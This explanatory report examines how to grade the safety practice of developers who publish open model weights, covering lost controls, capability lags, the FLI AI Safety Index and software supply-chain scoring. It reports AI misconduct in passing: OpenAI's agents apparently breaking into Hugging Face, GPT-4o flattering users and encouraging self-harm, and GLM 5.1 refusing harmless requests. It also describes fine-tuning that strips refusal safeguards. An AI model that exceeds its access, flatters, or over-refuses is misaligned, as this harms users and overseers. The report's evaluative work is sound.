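# How to Assess the Safety Practice of Developers Who Release Open Model Weights

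## What a developer can no longer control once weights are public

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learns in training, are available for anyone to download. There are often hundreds of billions of them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without involving its developer. Some of the most capable AI systems are now released this way. Judging the safety practice of the companies that release them is difficult because the usual ways of keeping a model safe assume that people can use it only through its developer. Publishing the weights permanently removes that restriction.

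Hosting a model means loading its weights onto a server and answering the requests that people send. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so every request passes through servers that they or their chosen partners run. This lets them apply service-side controls, such as filtering, monitoring, banning accounts and going back to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves. Weight-level safeguards are built into the weights, so every downloaded copy contains them. The common example is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

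Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, perhaps to teach it a language or adapt it to legal drafting. The resulting model is a derivative, as is a model made by merging two models or by compressing one to fit on a smaller machine.

People often call open-weight models "open source", mostly wrongly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, point out that most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Meta's Llama models also carry restrictive licence conditions. A fully open release includes weights, data and code and sets no limits on use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none supplied the required account of the training data. However, a Swiss public consortium published everything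 for its national model, and the chipmaker Nvidia releases most of the data behind its Nemotron models. Missing data is a real handicap for assessors, because they can run an open-weight model and still not know what its developer left out of the training set.

### One release, from upload to a stranger's server

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within weeks, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, was running the model on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff downloaded the files from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They used a compressed version that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to check that the compression had not seriously harmed performance. Because they sent no requests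 to Z.ai's own service, any filters and account rules Z.ai applies there did not affect CAISI's work.

CAISI is a benign outside user and left the model's refusal training in place, but nothing obliges others to do the same. Someone can fine-tune GLM-5.2 and upload the result under a new name, a second person can compress that version, and a third can charge for access to it by the request. The eventual user may never have heard of Z.ai. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have already published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. It adds that long chains of modification, often across several countries, let any participant introduce harmful behaviour and make it hard to say who is accountable.

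Popular open-weight models can have more derivatives than any developer could inspect. Roughly 180 to 210 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models appeared on Hugging Face each day through the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which cites the autumn edition. Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in a statement to Fortune (2026) in August, so the two totals almost certainly count different things.

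### Which controls survive the download

The table takes seven common controls and gives the position for a copy that runs outside the developer's own service.

| Control | After release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Stop | A developer can publish a filter with the model, but whoever runs the model can leave it off |
| Account bans | Stop | A downloaded copy needs no account |
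| Usage monitoring | Stops | The developer sees download counts and public derivatives, but no requests or answers |
| Rollback | Stops | Taking the files down slows new downloads and leaves existing copies untouched |
| Refusal training | Works weakly | Every copy starts with it, but a user with the weights can remove it |
| Filtering of training data | Works, within limits | The model never learned the material, so there is less for a user to bring back |
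| Licence terms | Work weakly | They restrain identifiable companies that fear a lawsuit |

"Stop" in the first row needs a little qualification. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, describes published filters as trivial to disable but still worth having. They protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and they save work for companies that want to build a safe product on the model. A developer who supplies good filters deserves some credit, though much less than a host who runs them.

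The clearest loss is the ability to roll back a release. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Hugging Face or GitHub can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who already has the files can keep using them or post them elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

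Filtering the training data performs best, and it is the only row where the developer's work before release provides most of the protection. AISI, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that removing harmful material from the training data resisted hostile fine-tuning more than ten times as well as defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as favourable for filtering out a whole scientific or engineering domain, but poor for general tendencies such as toxicity. They consider offensive hacking an open question, because defenders use the same knowledge. They also complain that developers' documentation often omits how much data was filtered. Outsiders can therefore seldom verify the safeguard that is most likely to last.

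Licences vary in how much they restrict use. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, while *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes other developers moving towards custom and more exclusionary terms. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. But over 80% of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters carry fairly permissive licences, according to Hugging Face figures in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*. Their developers therefore have little to enforce, even against someone they could find.

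The contrast with closed models is not absolute, for two reasons. Users get around the safeguards of closed models too, and thieves could steal closed weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Many open-weight developers also sell hosted access to the same model, where all seven controls can work. CAISI warned that tests run through such services might give different results from its own, especially on safeguards. An assessor who tests only the hosted version learns rather little about the downloadable one.

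### What openness gives in return

The developer's loss of control also benefits users. AISI notes that they can host the model privately without sending data back to the developer, adapt it to specific tasks, and rely on a base that the provider can't alter or withdraw. The last benefit follows from the fact that release is irreversible. For example, a hospital that builds on a downloaded model need not worry that the model will change overnight.

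Outside inspection is the benefit of open weights most directly relevant to safety. Casper and colleagues observe that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier, and some of AISI's own research depends on having weights. When more people inspect a model, someone is more likely to find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed.

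Publishing weights also lets more people use and shape the technology. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without published weights most of the world can only rent access to one. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Having many capable models that nobody can switch off also leaves less power with a few companies.

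Defenders of openness sometimes also argue that it makes everyone more secure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company defended itself with GLM-5.2. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, who calls this overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The objection seems right for highly capable hacking models, but it doesn't apply to the cassava app. The case for publishing a model is strongest when the model isn't capable enough to do serious harm.

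### Who publishes, and how far behind they are

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in September, DeepSeek its latest V4.1 Flash in October and Alibaba Qwen3.8-27B in August, and the phone maker Xiaomi publishes the MiMo series. The main American models are Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5, Reflection's Beam and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. National labels can mislead, though, because most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which used Hugging Face's data.

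An assessor can use the lag between open and closed models to estimate when a dangerous ability that exists today only behind service-side controls might appear without them. On general ability, the lag is a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day its weights came out, and Ergo was 175 days behind. In a May analysis, the research group Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

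*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, on which GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it rests on a smaller set of tests. AISI also can't tell from these runs whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

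AISI's figures suggest that the gap is closing, but Epoch AI's do not. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four months in May. Its *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, then the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, trailed by 6 to 7 months. The methods differ too much to draw a trend through all of these figures.

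It is also unclear whether the errors overstate or understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, but concedes that poor third-party hosting may have lowered the open models' private scores. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underrate open models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. A single figure also hides large differences between tasks. Mozilla's comparison, which rests mostly on vendors' own tests, puts Kimi K3 half a point behind the best closed model at agent work in a computer terminal and far behind on expert knowledge work.

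In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3, released in September, level with closed models from just before that jump. A model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each.

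### Who needs an assessment

Organisations that publish safety indexes rank developers, and they need a way to score a company that has no user accounts to ban. Their readers will compare that score directly with those of closed developers.

A company that downloads a model becomes its host and takes over every control in the table that the developer has lost. It therefore needs to know which filters it must supply and whether it will hear about flaws in the model. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge in using open models.

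Regulators have to decide whether open-weight releases call for extra duties, such as stricter testing, or for exemptions. So far they have often used cruder measures. An October 2026 order from the US Department of Homeland Security restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement. Brand and Lambert could not tell whether it covers models that other companies fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on those models' outputs. An assessment of practice would let an agency set conditions on what a developer does, instead of basing restrictions on the developer's identity as this order does.

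Hosting platforms decide what to list, label or remove. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models and can't examine each one, but 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads, so a platform could reasonably ask for an assessment of the most popular models first. That would miss an obscure derivative built for harm, which can do damage with only a few users.

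## Choosing measures that are fair to open and closed developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on safety. Three of them publish the weights of their flagship models, and all three did badly. Mistral, which came last, objects that the method penalises open release. Whether or not Mistral is right, an assessor has to know which measures of safety practice still mean the same thing once the weights are public, and what to use instead of the others.

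### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. Its staff gather evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Each indicator covers one practice or result, such as whether outsiders can test a model before release. The evidence covers the period up to 3 June 2026 and comes mostly from public documents, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Z.ai was the only one of the three open-weight developers to answer it.

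A panel of seven outside experts then grades the companies. A reviewer gives each company one letter grade for a whole domain, on the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may treat an indicator as decisive while another ignores it. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades to get an overall score.

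| Company | Flagship weights | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Closed | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Closed | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) |
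| Z.ai | Open | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | Closed | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | Open | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Open | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) |

Each letter grade covers a range of scores. An F is any score below 0.7, so Mistral can have five Fs and still average 0.33.

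The grades are already somewhat dated. The panel looked at Mistral Large 3, and Mistral has since released a trillion-parameter successor, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. The index also predates the policy DeepSeek published in December 2026.

### Does the index penalise open release?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports Mistral's reply that the index penalises open-source efforts like its own. Businesses that download a Mistral model decide how to fine-tune and deploy it, and can add whatever controls their setting requires. Mistral also sees a risk in a few companies deciding privately what is safe for everyone else, and it presents open models, which outsiders can examine, as the check on that power.

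The complaint has some basis. One of the nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning", mostly records whether a company published its weights, which the assessor already knew. For the six companies with closed flagships, the Future of Life Institute records "Frontier model weights protected". For Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, it records fully released weights and "No tamper-resistant safeguards". A closed company gets the better entry by not publishing, even if it discloses nothing about its weights, because the institute then assumes they are inaccessible. There is no sign that anyone tested how hard the open models' safeguards are to remove. The supporting links go to download pages or, in Mistral's case, to a Google search for the model's name.

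Even so, the entry doesn't seem to have determined anyone's grade. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all have the same entry, but their grades for the domain were C-, D- and F. Two developers with closed weights also got low grades. Meta got a D-, and xAI got an F after its Grok model produced sexualised images of real people, including children.

The arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Each domain makes up a sixth of the total. If the fine-tuning entry was the only reason for Mistral's F in Current Harms, that F was a zero, and a fair grade would have matched Z.ai's C-, worth 1.7, the correction would add 1.7/6 = 0.28. Mistral's total would rise from 0.33 to 0.61, which is still an F and below xAI's failing 0.65. A C- can stand for anything from 1.7 to just under 2.0. At the top of that range, the correction would be 0.33 and Mistral would reach 0.66, about level with xAI and still failing.

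Those are very generous assumptions. If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, raising this one from an F to an A would add 4.0/54, or about 0.07, to a company's overall score.

The safety benchmarks explain more of Mistral's F. Mistral Large 3 came last of eight models on all four in the domain, though its last place on HELM Safety is doubtful. HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, averages five tests, including a social bias test called BBQ that accepts only exact matches to the answer key. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, which looks like a formatting failure, and its published average leaves out that score, while Mistral's includes its 0.14. Without BBQ, Mistral would average 0.805 and overtake Z.ai on 0.765. This is unfair to Mistral, but it has nothing to do with open weights, and it doesn't affect Mistral's last places on the other three benchmarks.

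On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model declines requests it should decline, Z.ai's model scored 0.94, DeepSeek's 0.78 and Mistral's 0.40. Mistral might answer that it leaves refusals to its customers on purpose, but Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models refuse far more even though those companies' customers are just as free to add controls.

Most of Mistral's other failing grades concern things that an open-weight developer can do as easily as a closed one. The institute found no published safety framework, no reported tests for dangerous capabilities and no whistleblower policy, and Mistral didn't answer the survey. The institute also faults Mistral's leadership for playing down the risks of advanced AI. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has since told CNBC that the US safety debate is a cover for rivals' "negligence" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). Filters added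 by customers can't make up for a lack of testing by the developer. A safety framework can also deal with open release. Meta's requires the mitigations for an open-weight model to withstand attackers who train the model further.

Mistral's point about power is stronger. None of the 37 indicators measures the concentration of power, and the institute lists it among the harms that Current Harms does not capture. Axios reports that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. Reviewers with those views may well think worse of open release. Outsiders cannot check whether such views affected the grades, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential and lets reviewers choose their own weights.

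### Credit for safeguards that a downloader can remove

There is also a bias in favor of open developers, which Mistral didn't mention. AIR-Bench tests models with 5,694 requests across 314 risk categories. Of the eight models that the Future of Life Institute lists, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 had the best score, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.93. The scores are this close even though people can download GLM 5.1 and train away its refusals, which they can't do with GPT-5.5.

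A high refusal rate can mislead in other ways too. GLM 5.1 has the top score on the general refusal benchmark but scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, so it may be refusing harmless requests as well. It also scored 98.4 out of 100 on a set of hazardous expert virology questions, where lower is better, so it apparently answered nearly all of the questions that matter most for a biological attack.

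Some of Z.ai's other credit also depends on its hosted service. Z.ai has no published safety framework, but reviewers raised its Safety Frameworks grade slightly because it has a dedicated safety team. The team's listed work is preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards), building safety classifiers and running an "online safety controller". Much of this work protects people who use Z.ai's own service but not those who use a copy of the model on someone else's server.

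Watermarking has the same weakness. The institute marks the Chinese companies as watermarking their output because a national standard requires them to label AI-generated content, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the labels off. Releasing the weights helps a developer's result on the privacy indicator, where part of the evidence is whether users can host the model privately, even though another indicator in the same domain counts release against the developer.

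The net effect differs by company. Current Harms is Z.ai's best domain, and without it Z.ai's overall score would drop from 0.88 to about 0.7, while Mistral's would rise from 0.33 to 0.40 at most. This is hard to describe as a general penalty on openness. The domain rewards an open-weight developer whose model refuses a lot as shipped, even if the refusals are easy to remove.

### Sorting the 37 indicators

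An assessor can keep most of the index and revise the rest. An indicator applies unchanged if the practice it measures does as much for the safety of a downloaded copy as for a hosted one. If the question behind it still matters but can no longer be answered with the usual evidence, the assessor needs to rewrite the indicator to use different evidence. An indicator is meaningless if nothing the developer does could make a difference to the downloaded copy.

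| Domain | Apply unchanged | Need another form | Lose their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 2: human uplift trials, independent review of evaluations | 4: dangerous-capability tests, elicitation, external testing before release, bug bounties | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 7: four safety benchmarks, protection from fine-tuning, safety incidents, military use | 2: watermarking, user privacy |
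| Safety Frameworks | 3: risk identification, risk analysis, risk governance | 1: risk treatment | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 4: all | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 4: all | 0 | 0 |
| Information Sharing | 8: behaviour specification, five voluntary commitments, candour about extreme risks, policy engagement | 1: incident reporting | 1: system prompts |
| **Total** | **21** | **13** | **3** |

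Some of these placements are debatable. TrustLLM, one of the four benchmarks, could arguably stay as it is, because it mostly tests qualities such as truthfulness and fairness that few downloaders would want to remove. Moving an indicator or two wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Some measures can apply unchanged to open developers. One is human uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without an AI's help. The Future of Life Institute already says that these trials should use models without safety filters, which suits an open release well. Measures of whistleblower protection, company structure and safety research can also stay the same, because these don't depend on how a company distributes its models.

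Open-weight developers also have the least excuse for scoring poorly on these indicators. Two domains, Existential Safety and Governance and Accountability, need no adjustment, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F in both. The governance grades need some caution, because an F there may reflect missing evidence more than misconduct. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat such gaps. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

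Some measures apply to open developers in a different form, and the most important of these are tests for dangerous capabilities. These tests depend on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or more time to think. Several closed developers also test a "helpful-only" version, which has had no training to refuse. The public will never receive that version from a closed developer, but a determined misuser of an open-weight model will have something close to it soon after release, so it should be the main version an open-weight developer tests. Outside testers need access to it before the weights are uploaded, because the developer can't withdraw the model if they find a problem later.

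Assessors should run the benchmarks twice, once on the model as released and once after a tampering test, in which testers change the weights to remove the safeguards. The first score still matters to ordinary users, who mostly don't modify the model. The fine-tuning indicator should report how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. That would distinguish between open-weight developers, which the present entry can't do.

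An assessor who counts military use can easily blame a developer for other people's decisions. The index's entry for DeepSeek includes a military vehicle that the Chinese state arms company Norinco built using DeepSeek's AI, and Chinese military hospitals that run its models. Anyone can download those models, so neither case shows that DeepSeek helped. The entry also cites a US official's claim that DeepSeek gave the military access to more than its public models, which, if true, was DeepSeek's own decision. A fair version of the indicator would count contracts and direct support, and the assessment of the release itself would cover uses that required only a download.

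Incident response raises a similar problem. OpenAI's entry describes its ability to roll back a model worldwide, but a developer can't roll back copies that others have downloaded. An assessor should instead ask how an open-weight developer learns from other people about harm involving its model, and what it does next. Bug bounties likewise need a way to pass reported flaws on to the people running copies.

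Three indicators are no longer meaningful for a downloaded model. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a host gives a model before a user types anything. Whoever runs a downloaded copy writes their own, so the developer has nothing comparable to disclose. The developer also never receives that user's conversations, so full marks for privacy would reward it for not misusing data it never had. It is better to leave these three indicators out for the downloaded model and apply them to the developer's hosted service, if it has one.

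The assessor also has to choose the right models to grade. The institute generally looks at each company's flagship, so it lists Alibaba as a closed developer based on Qwen 3.5 Max. It classes Alibaba's open Qwen models as "non-frontier", along with OpenAI's gpt-oss. An index that follows flagships can therefore miss some of the most widely copied models. Anyone assessing open-weight practice should grade each major open-weight release, even when the company's flagship is closed.

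### What SaferAI's ratings do differently

The nonprofit SaferAI has a narrower focus and rates companies' published safety frameworks, which set out the risks they will look for and what they will do about them. The Future of Life Institute takes the indicators and much of the evidence for its Safety Frameworks domain from SaferAI, but its own panel does the scoring.

This approach avoids both biases described above, because it gives a company no credit for a high refusal rate or for merely keeping its weights private. Open release mainly affects the assessment of risk treatment, which covers containment (controlling who has access to the model), safeguards in use, and monitoring throughout the model's life. Publishing the weights ends containment and most monitoring. A framework written for a hosted service will therefore have a gap here, which an open-weight developer can fill by explaining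 what it will do before release instead.

The drawback of rating safety frameworks is that a framework can be much better or worse than the company's conduct. Ratings also can't separate a careful open-weight developer from a careless one if neither has a framework. When the institute gathered its evidence, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral had signed general safety commitments but had no frameworks of their own.

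### Should publishing the weights count against a developer?

How to sort the measures depends on what a developer is responsible for, and people disagree about that. One view is that an assessor should score only what the developer controls. Marking a company down for failing to ban users it can't identify seems unfair, and it is also uninformative, since every open-weight developer would score zero on that measure.

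However, if assessors always drop indicators that don't apply, a company can raise its score by giving up control of its model. Suppose a company hosts a model and scores 3.0 on each of six indicators but 0 on three others, which cover monitoring, account bans and rollback. Its average is 2.0. If it then publishes the weights, the assessor drops those three indicators and the average rises to 3.0, even though the company has fixed nothing and its users are less protected.

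The other view is that the developer is responsible for choosing to release the weights, since it knows beforehand which controls will stop working and nobody forces it to publish. This closes the loophole, but it can easily go too far. A flat deduction would treat a small model that diagnoses cassava disease like one that can attack corporate networks. An assessor could also penalize the same decision three times by taking marks off for missing monitoring, missing rollback and removable refusals.

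To be consistent, an assessor who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of an open developer's decision to publish model weights must also weigh those of a closed developer's decision to withhold them.

The most defensible approach uses each view for a different part of the assessment. For testing, documentation, governance and the handling of flaws, the assessor should ask only for what the developer can do. The decision to publish should count once, separately, and should carry more weight the more harm the model could do without its safeguards. The cassava model would not be marked down for its release under this approach, but a developer whose model can turn published security fixes into working attacks would need to show why releasing it was reasonable.

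### Reporting practice and exposure separately

An assessor can also publish separate results for the two questions. The practice result covers how well the developer did what was within its power. The exposure result covers the remaining risk, including what someone with the weights could do after removing the safeguards and how much of that they couldn't already do with other available models.

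Based on a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) make the related argument in *EvalSafetyGap* that assessors should report evidence on capability, robust behaviour and openness about governance separately, because a single safety score doesn't show which of the three the evidence supports. These categories fit the split between practice and exposure fairly well, since openness about governance is part of practice, while capability and robust behaviour together largely determine exposure.

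Reporting practice and exposure as separate results would make several of the cases above easier to interpret. Z.ai's high refusal score would count under practice as a sign of some effort, but would count for little under exposure unless the refusals survived tampering. xAI would get credit for the lower exposure that comes with closed weights, but this would not imply that its practice was good. If a developer tested thoroughly and then released a very dangerous model, readers would see both its strong practice result and its alarming exposure result.

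Closed developers would also need an exposure result, based on how easily users can get around the safeguards and how well the company protects the weights from theft. Protection against theft is hard to judge from outside. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. An exposure result for a closed model may therefore be less certain than one for an open model, which anybody can download and test.

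The main practical objection to reporting two figures is that readers want a ranking. Journalists and procurement officers may average the figures or quote whichever suits them. An assessor who must give one overall grade needs explicit rules for combining the two figures, and should still publish both.

Exposure can also change even if the developer does nothing. If a rival releases a stronger model, the risk that the earlier release adds will shrink, although the total risk to the public has grown. Each exposure result therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison. The practice result should stay the same, because a rival's release doesn't improve the developer's original testing.

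## What software supply-chain frameworks check and how far they fit models

Most software is assembled from packages, which are reusable code that other people wrote and published, often for free. *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) quotes industry figures showing that even small applications now contain about 180 packages on average. A company that uses a package usually has no contract with the people who wrote it and may not know who they are. If one of them is careless or malicious, every program that includes the package can inherit the problem.

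A contributor to xz Utils, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux, spent about two years earning the maintainer's trust, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in two releases. An engineer found it largely by luck while investigating slow logins.

Someone who downloads model weights depends on strangers, just as someone who installs a software package does, so the checks used for packages may also work for models. Most of these checks examine how people run a project rather than what its code does, because few users have time to read the code in 180 packages.

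### What the frameworks ask for

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry group hosted by the Linux Foundation. Its Scorecard program examines a project's repository, the online folder that holds the code and a history of every change. Scorecard has 18 checks, each scored from 0 to 10. Code-Review checks whether a second person approves changes, and Security-Policy checks whether the repository has a file named SECURITY.md. Branch-Protection checks the settings that protect the main copy of the code. According to OpenSSF, a project earns 3 out of 10 for blocking both deletion of that copy and forced overwriting of its history, and 6 if it also requires a reviewer's approval.

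The overall score is an average weighted by risk. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the weights as 10 for a check on a critical risk, 7.5 for a high risk, 5 for a medium risk and 2.5 for a low risk.

overall score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

When Scorecard finds too little evidence for a check, it records −1 and leaves the check out of the average, which counts high-risk checks three times as much as low-risk ones. Suppose a project gets 10 for code review (high risk), 0 for its licence (low risk) and −1 for signing its releases (high risk). Its score is 7.5, but it would be 4.3 if the project had clearly failed the signing check. Missing evidence can therefore raise a score. A developer could gain in a similar way by publishing its model weights if assessors dropped every control that no longer applied.

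*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) deals with this by also reporting the share of checks that returned −1. It covers 5,937 research software repositories, whose median score was 2.9, compared with 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects. Anyone scoring model developers should also report the share of −1 results, because otherwise a company that publishes nothing could look better than one that publishes evidence of a weakness.

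OpenSSF doesn't treat the overall score as definitive either. It calls every step of the scoring "opinionated" and suggests that users who need a particular practice check for it directly.

OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) takes this approach. It has no total score, only requirements that a project either meets or doesn't. The version of 28 August 2026 has 64 of them:

| Level | Intended for | Requirements added | Examples |
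|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any project, code or not | 24 | Multi-factor login for anyone changing sensitive settings; a published security contact |
| 2 | Code projects with at least two maintainers and a few regular users | 19 | Automated tests before the project accepts a change; a disclosure policy with a time frame for responding |
| 3 | Code projects with many regular users | 21 | Approval of each change by someone other than its author; an analysis of how attackers might target the software |

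An outsider can verify many of these from public records. OpenSSF also runs a website where developers earn a badge by filling in the answers themselves, so an assessor should note whether a claim is based on public records or the developer's own answers.

The *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses on the organisation that produces the software. It sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering and unauthorised access, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice has tasks, with optional examples of how to carry them out. The practices include reviewing human-readable code for vulnerabilities and testing the executable program.

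NIST expects organisations to choose practices from the SSDF according to their risks, costs and circumstances, rather than use it as a checklist. Two companies can therefore both follow it while doing quite different things. This flexibility is sensible for producers but makes them harder to compare from outside.

Version 1.1, from February 2022, was still the final version on NIST's website in mid-April 2026. NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of March 2026. According to NIST, the draft adds one practice on improving security processes over time and another on delivering updates reliably.

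In July 2024, NIST published an AI supplement, SP 800-218A, for use alongside version 1.1. It adds practices and tasks specific to building AI models, such as checking training data for tampering and protecting the weights from unauthorised access and changes. An open-weight developer needs to control access to the weights only until release, whereas a closed developer needs to do so for as long as the model is in use. The open-weight developer still has to prevent unauthorised changes to the weights before releasing them.

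Anyone can run Scorecard on a public repository, but for an open-weight model it would mostly grade the code that loads and runs the weights. Training takes place in private, and the repository may contain no trace of it. The SSDF covers what happens inside the company, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account.

### Whether higher scores mean safer software

Zahan and colleagues tested this in 2022 and got the opposite of the expected result. They used two public databases to count the known vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python packages. They then built four statistical models to predict a package's count from its scores on individual Scorecard checks.

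The four models predicted vulnerability counts poorly. The best had an R² of 12%, meaning it accounted for 12% of the variation in those counts. Two others reached 9% and 11%, and the last was slightly negative, so guessing the average for every package would have worked better. The team also tested the overall Scorecard score by itself. Each extra point was associated with about half a vulnerability more, and the score explained only 4% of the variation.

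Zahan and colleagues don't conclude that good practice makes software worse. The average package in their sample had 72 million downloads a year, and they didn't control for popularity, which attracts more people looking for security holes. The time periods also differed, since Scorecard covered the previous 90 days of activity and the databases covered a package's whole life.

They also doubt both the vulnerability counts and the Scorecard results. Researchers who examined OpenMRS, a medical records system, with five detection techniques found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the public record listed 11. Some Scorecard checks were also wrong. At the time, a project with no automated workflows got full marks for having safe ones, and 99% of packages failed a check that depended on joining a particular certification programme.

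Every package in the sample also had at least one known vulnerability, which may be a more serious limitation than any of these. If good practice keeps some packages free of reported vulnerabilities, the study could not have detected this. The paper still recommends active maintenance, code review, branch protection and a security policy as ways to improve security. These practices helped predict vulnerability counts in the paper's models, but this does not show that adopting them would lower the counts.

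Zahan and Williams fixed several of these problems in 2025. They studied about 147,000 npm packages, including many with no known vulnerabilities, and counted only the vulnerabilities open at the time. Individual Scorecard checks now explained 38% of the variation in vulnerability counts. They also paired projects that scored above the median with projects below it, matching them on age, size, contributors, dependencies and downloads. The higher-scoring projects had fewer open vulnerabilities and were quicker to make routine updates.

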